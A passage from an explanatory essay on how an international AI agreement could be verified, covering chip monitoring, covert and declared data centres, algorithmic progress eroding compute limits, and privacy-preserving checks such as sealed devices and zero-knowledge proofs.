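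| Cameras and power meters | Whether chips are running | Ordinary equipment, unproven against a hostile host |
| Checks built into chips | What kind of work chips are doing | Designs and some security features |
| Repeating declared work | Whether a developer reported its work truthfully | Research proposals |
| Tests of finished models | What the models can do | Tests by companies and governments, none under a treaty |
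| Whistleblower protection | Tips about sites and purposes | Laws in some countries |

MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of Scher and Thiergart's paper warns that existing AI chips may not be secure enough against a well-resourced state. Astral Codex Ten is more optimistic, estimating that the monitoring technology for Plan A would take one or two years to prepare. Its author has recommended grants to organisations building that technology, so he knows the field but also has a stake in it. Cost looks like a smaller obstacle. A podcast summary by Rodriguez and Cox estimates that the first hardware for the plan would cost less than $10 billion, and that the plan would add 0.1% to 1% to the price of each new data centre.

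Koopmanschap and Barten think an agreement need not wait for reliable ways to check what chips are being used for. If monitors could not tell what a group of chips was doing, they could have the host switch the chips off and then confirm that they stayed off. This is technically simple, but the host would lose the use of the chips, and few governments would sign an agreement that idled most of their data centres.

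### Cover inside a declared data centre

Critics can fairly say that an AI agreement would get suspicious buildings registered without making them safer, because the same chips can run a translation service and train a prohibited model. In Plan A, China would openly own far more chips than it could hide. If it owned a fifth of the scenario's 200 million H100-equivalents and monitors missed prohibited work on 1.25% of those chips, the undetected work would have as much computing power as the covert project.

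Koopmanschap and Barten instead consider hidden sites the problem most likely to defeat an agreement, because monitors can at least visit declared chips and shut them down. But they assume that monitoring of declared chips works, and they do not analyse how the United States and China would each confirm that the other was enforcing the rules properly. Until someone has tested workload checks against a skilled opponent, declared data centres deserve at least as much worry as hidden ones.

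Even weak workload checks would add to what intelligence can learn about a known data centre from outside, unless the checks made analysts or politicians careless. Without an agreement, the rival could legally do the same work in the same building. The cover objection is therefore strongest when the checks are poor and governments treat a passed check as proof.

There is some reason to expect that governments could fail to act on what monitoring shows. Algorism, an essay that its author drafted with AI systems and says he checked against the plan, points to failures in the AI Futures Project's own stories. In those stories the monitoring works, but regulators defer to companies, officials approve risky systems because they want to succeed, and leaders explain the warnings away. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that the plan explains in detail how to make computing visible but gives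 no procedures for making decisions. For much the same reason, more inspections could not settle the New START dispute over converted bombers.

Better algorithms would also undermine limits on computing, as Daley warned. Suppose researchers cut the computing needed for a dangerous model by two-thirds every year. A covert project that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today would need 10,000 in about two years and 1,000 in a little over four. An agreement that monitors could enforce when governments signed it would become unenforceable, even if everyone followed its rules.

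The monitors' reports might not reveal the decline. Suppose checks catch 90% of dangerous training runs above the limit and none below it. If better algorithms move half of the dangerous runs below the limit, monitors would catch only 45% of all dangerous runs but would still report a 90% detection rate. A minister who read only those reports would get the false reassurance that critics of the Chemical Weapons Convention feared. Intelligence officers who looked for dangerous models regardless of the legal limit would be less likely to make this mistake.

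One proposal is to lower the limit as algorithms improve. This keeps the rule meaningful but brings more buildings under it, including smaller ones that are harder to find. Scher and colleagues would also restrict dangerous AI research. If that slowed algorithmic progress so that the computing needed halved only every two years, it would take more than six years to fall tenfold, instead of two. But research is harder to monitor than chips, since a few people with modest equipment can work out an idea.

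Plan A would make research public so that no company could hide a dangerous breakthrough. Because a covert project could read the papers too, the plan would hold back new algorithms and let monitored projects advance mainly by adding chips, which a covert project cannot copy. This would preserve the monitored projects' lead but would also create the larger stock of chips that worries Davidson.

An agreement could also limit what models can do. Plan A sets a ceiling on capabilities that both countries raise together. Monitors would then have to test the models themselves, instead of using computing power to estimate how dangerous they are. According to MIRI, the science of testing is still at an early stage, and as of 2026 capabilities are growing faster than evaluators' ability to measure them. An agreement that slowed AI development might give evaluators time to catch up. Until then, a test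 that found a model under the ceiling would be weaker evidence than it appeared.

### Showing compliance without showing the model

Both governments would worry about what the other side's monitors could learn. The monitors would need the developer's code and data to repeat a training run, and access to a model to test it. Daley expects this fear to reinforce itself, as each demand for proof makes the host more suspicious. The most promising response is to design checks that reveal whether a developer has complied and almost nothing else.

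Physicists have tried this with nuclear warheads, whose designs are as secret as any AI model. In 2014 Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a way to confirm that a weapon matches a genuine one without recording its design. An inspector would send neutrons through the weapon into detectors that the owner had secretly loaded with a complementary pattern. If the weapon was genuine, the two patterns would add up to a uniform reading that contained no information about the design, while a fake would produce an uneven reading. Glaser, Goldston and colleagues later demonstrated the method in a laboratory, using patterns of metal cubes instead of real weapons.

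The record of an AI training run could stay inside the data centre, where a sealed computer would repeat the chosen segments, compare the fingerprints and send out only a pass or a fail. Monitors could test a finished model in the same way. They would need to confirm that it was the model the developer used, because a developer could submit a weaker one. MIRI thinks minimal versions of secure tests will probably be available soon, and wants the research to begin before governments need them.

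Cryptographers have made some progress towards a purely mathematical version. In 2024 Haochen Sun and two colleagues reported that their system, zkLLM, could prove in under 15 minutes that a language model with 13 billion parameters had computed its output correctly, without revealing those parameters, which are the numbers a model learns in training. But training a leading model takes billions of times more calculation than producing one such output, so nobody could yet prove a whole training run this way at a reasonable cost.

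Limiting how much data leaves the building is simpler. A leading model might occupy a terabyte, and a monitoring device that could send out only a kilobyte a day would need more than two million years to leak it. But the same device could send a two-page description of a new training method, about five kilobytes, in five days. A narrow channel therefore protects models far better than methods, so the developer would also have to control what information the device could collect.

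Each side would also have to trust the device. The host would suspect that a monitoring computer built by the other side was spying, and the other side would doubt the reports from one built by the host. Similarly, the United States designs many of the chips that China uses, so Chinese officials might not believe what an American security feature in them reported, or might fear that it had other functions. Separate devices that watch electricity use or network traffic are easier for both sides to take apart and examine, but Koopmanschap and Barten consider it an open question whether these could monitor every kind of chip.

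No two rival governments are known to have tried any of these methods on each other's AI systems. The laboratory results show that some of the principles work, but they cannot show whether the equipment would survive months in a building controlled by people who wanted it to fail. Companies could supply part of that evidence before any treaty by installing prototypes in their own data centres and paying outsiders to attack the prototypes. Governments could start by confirming that chips are switched off, which is the check that discloses least.
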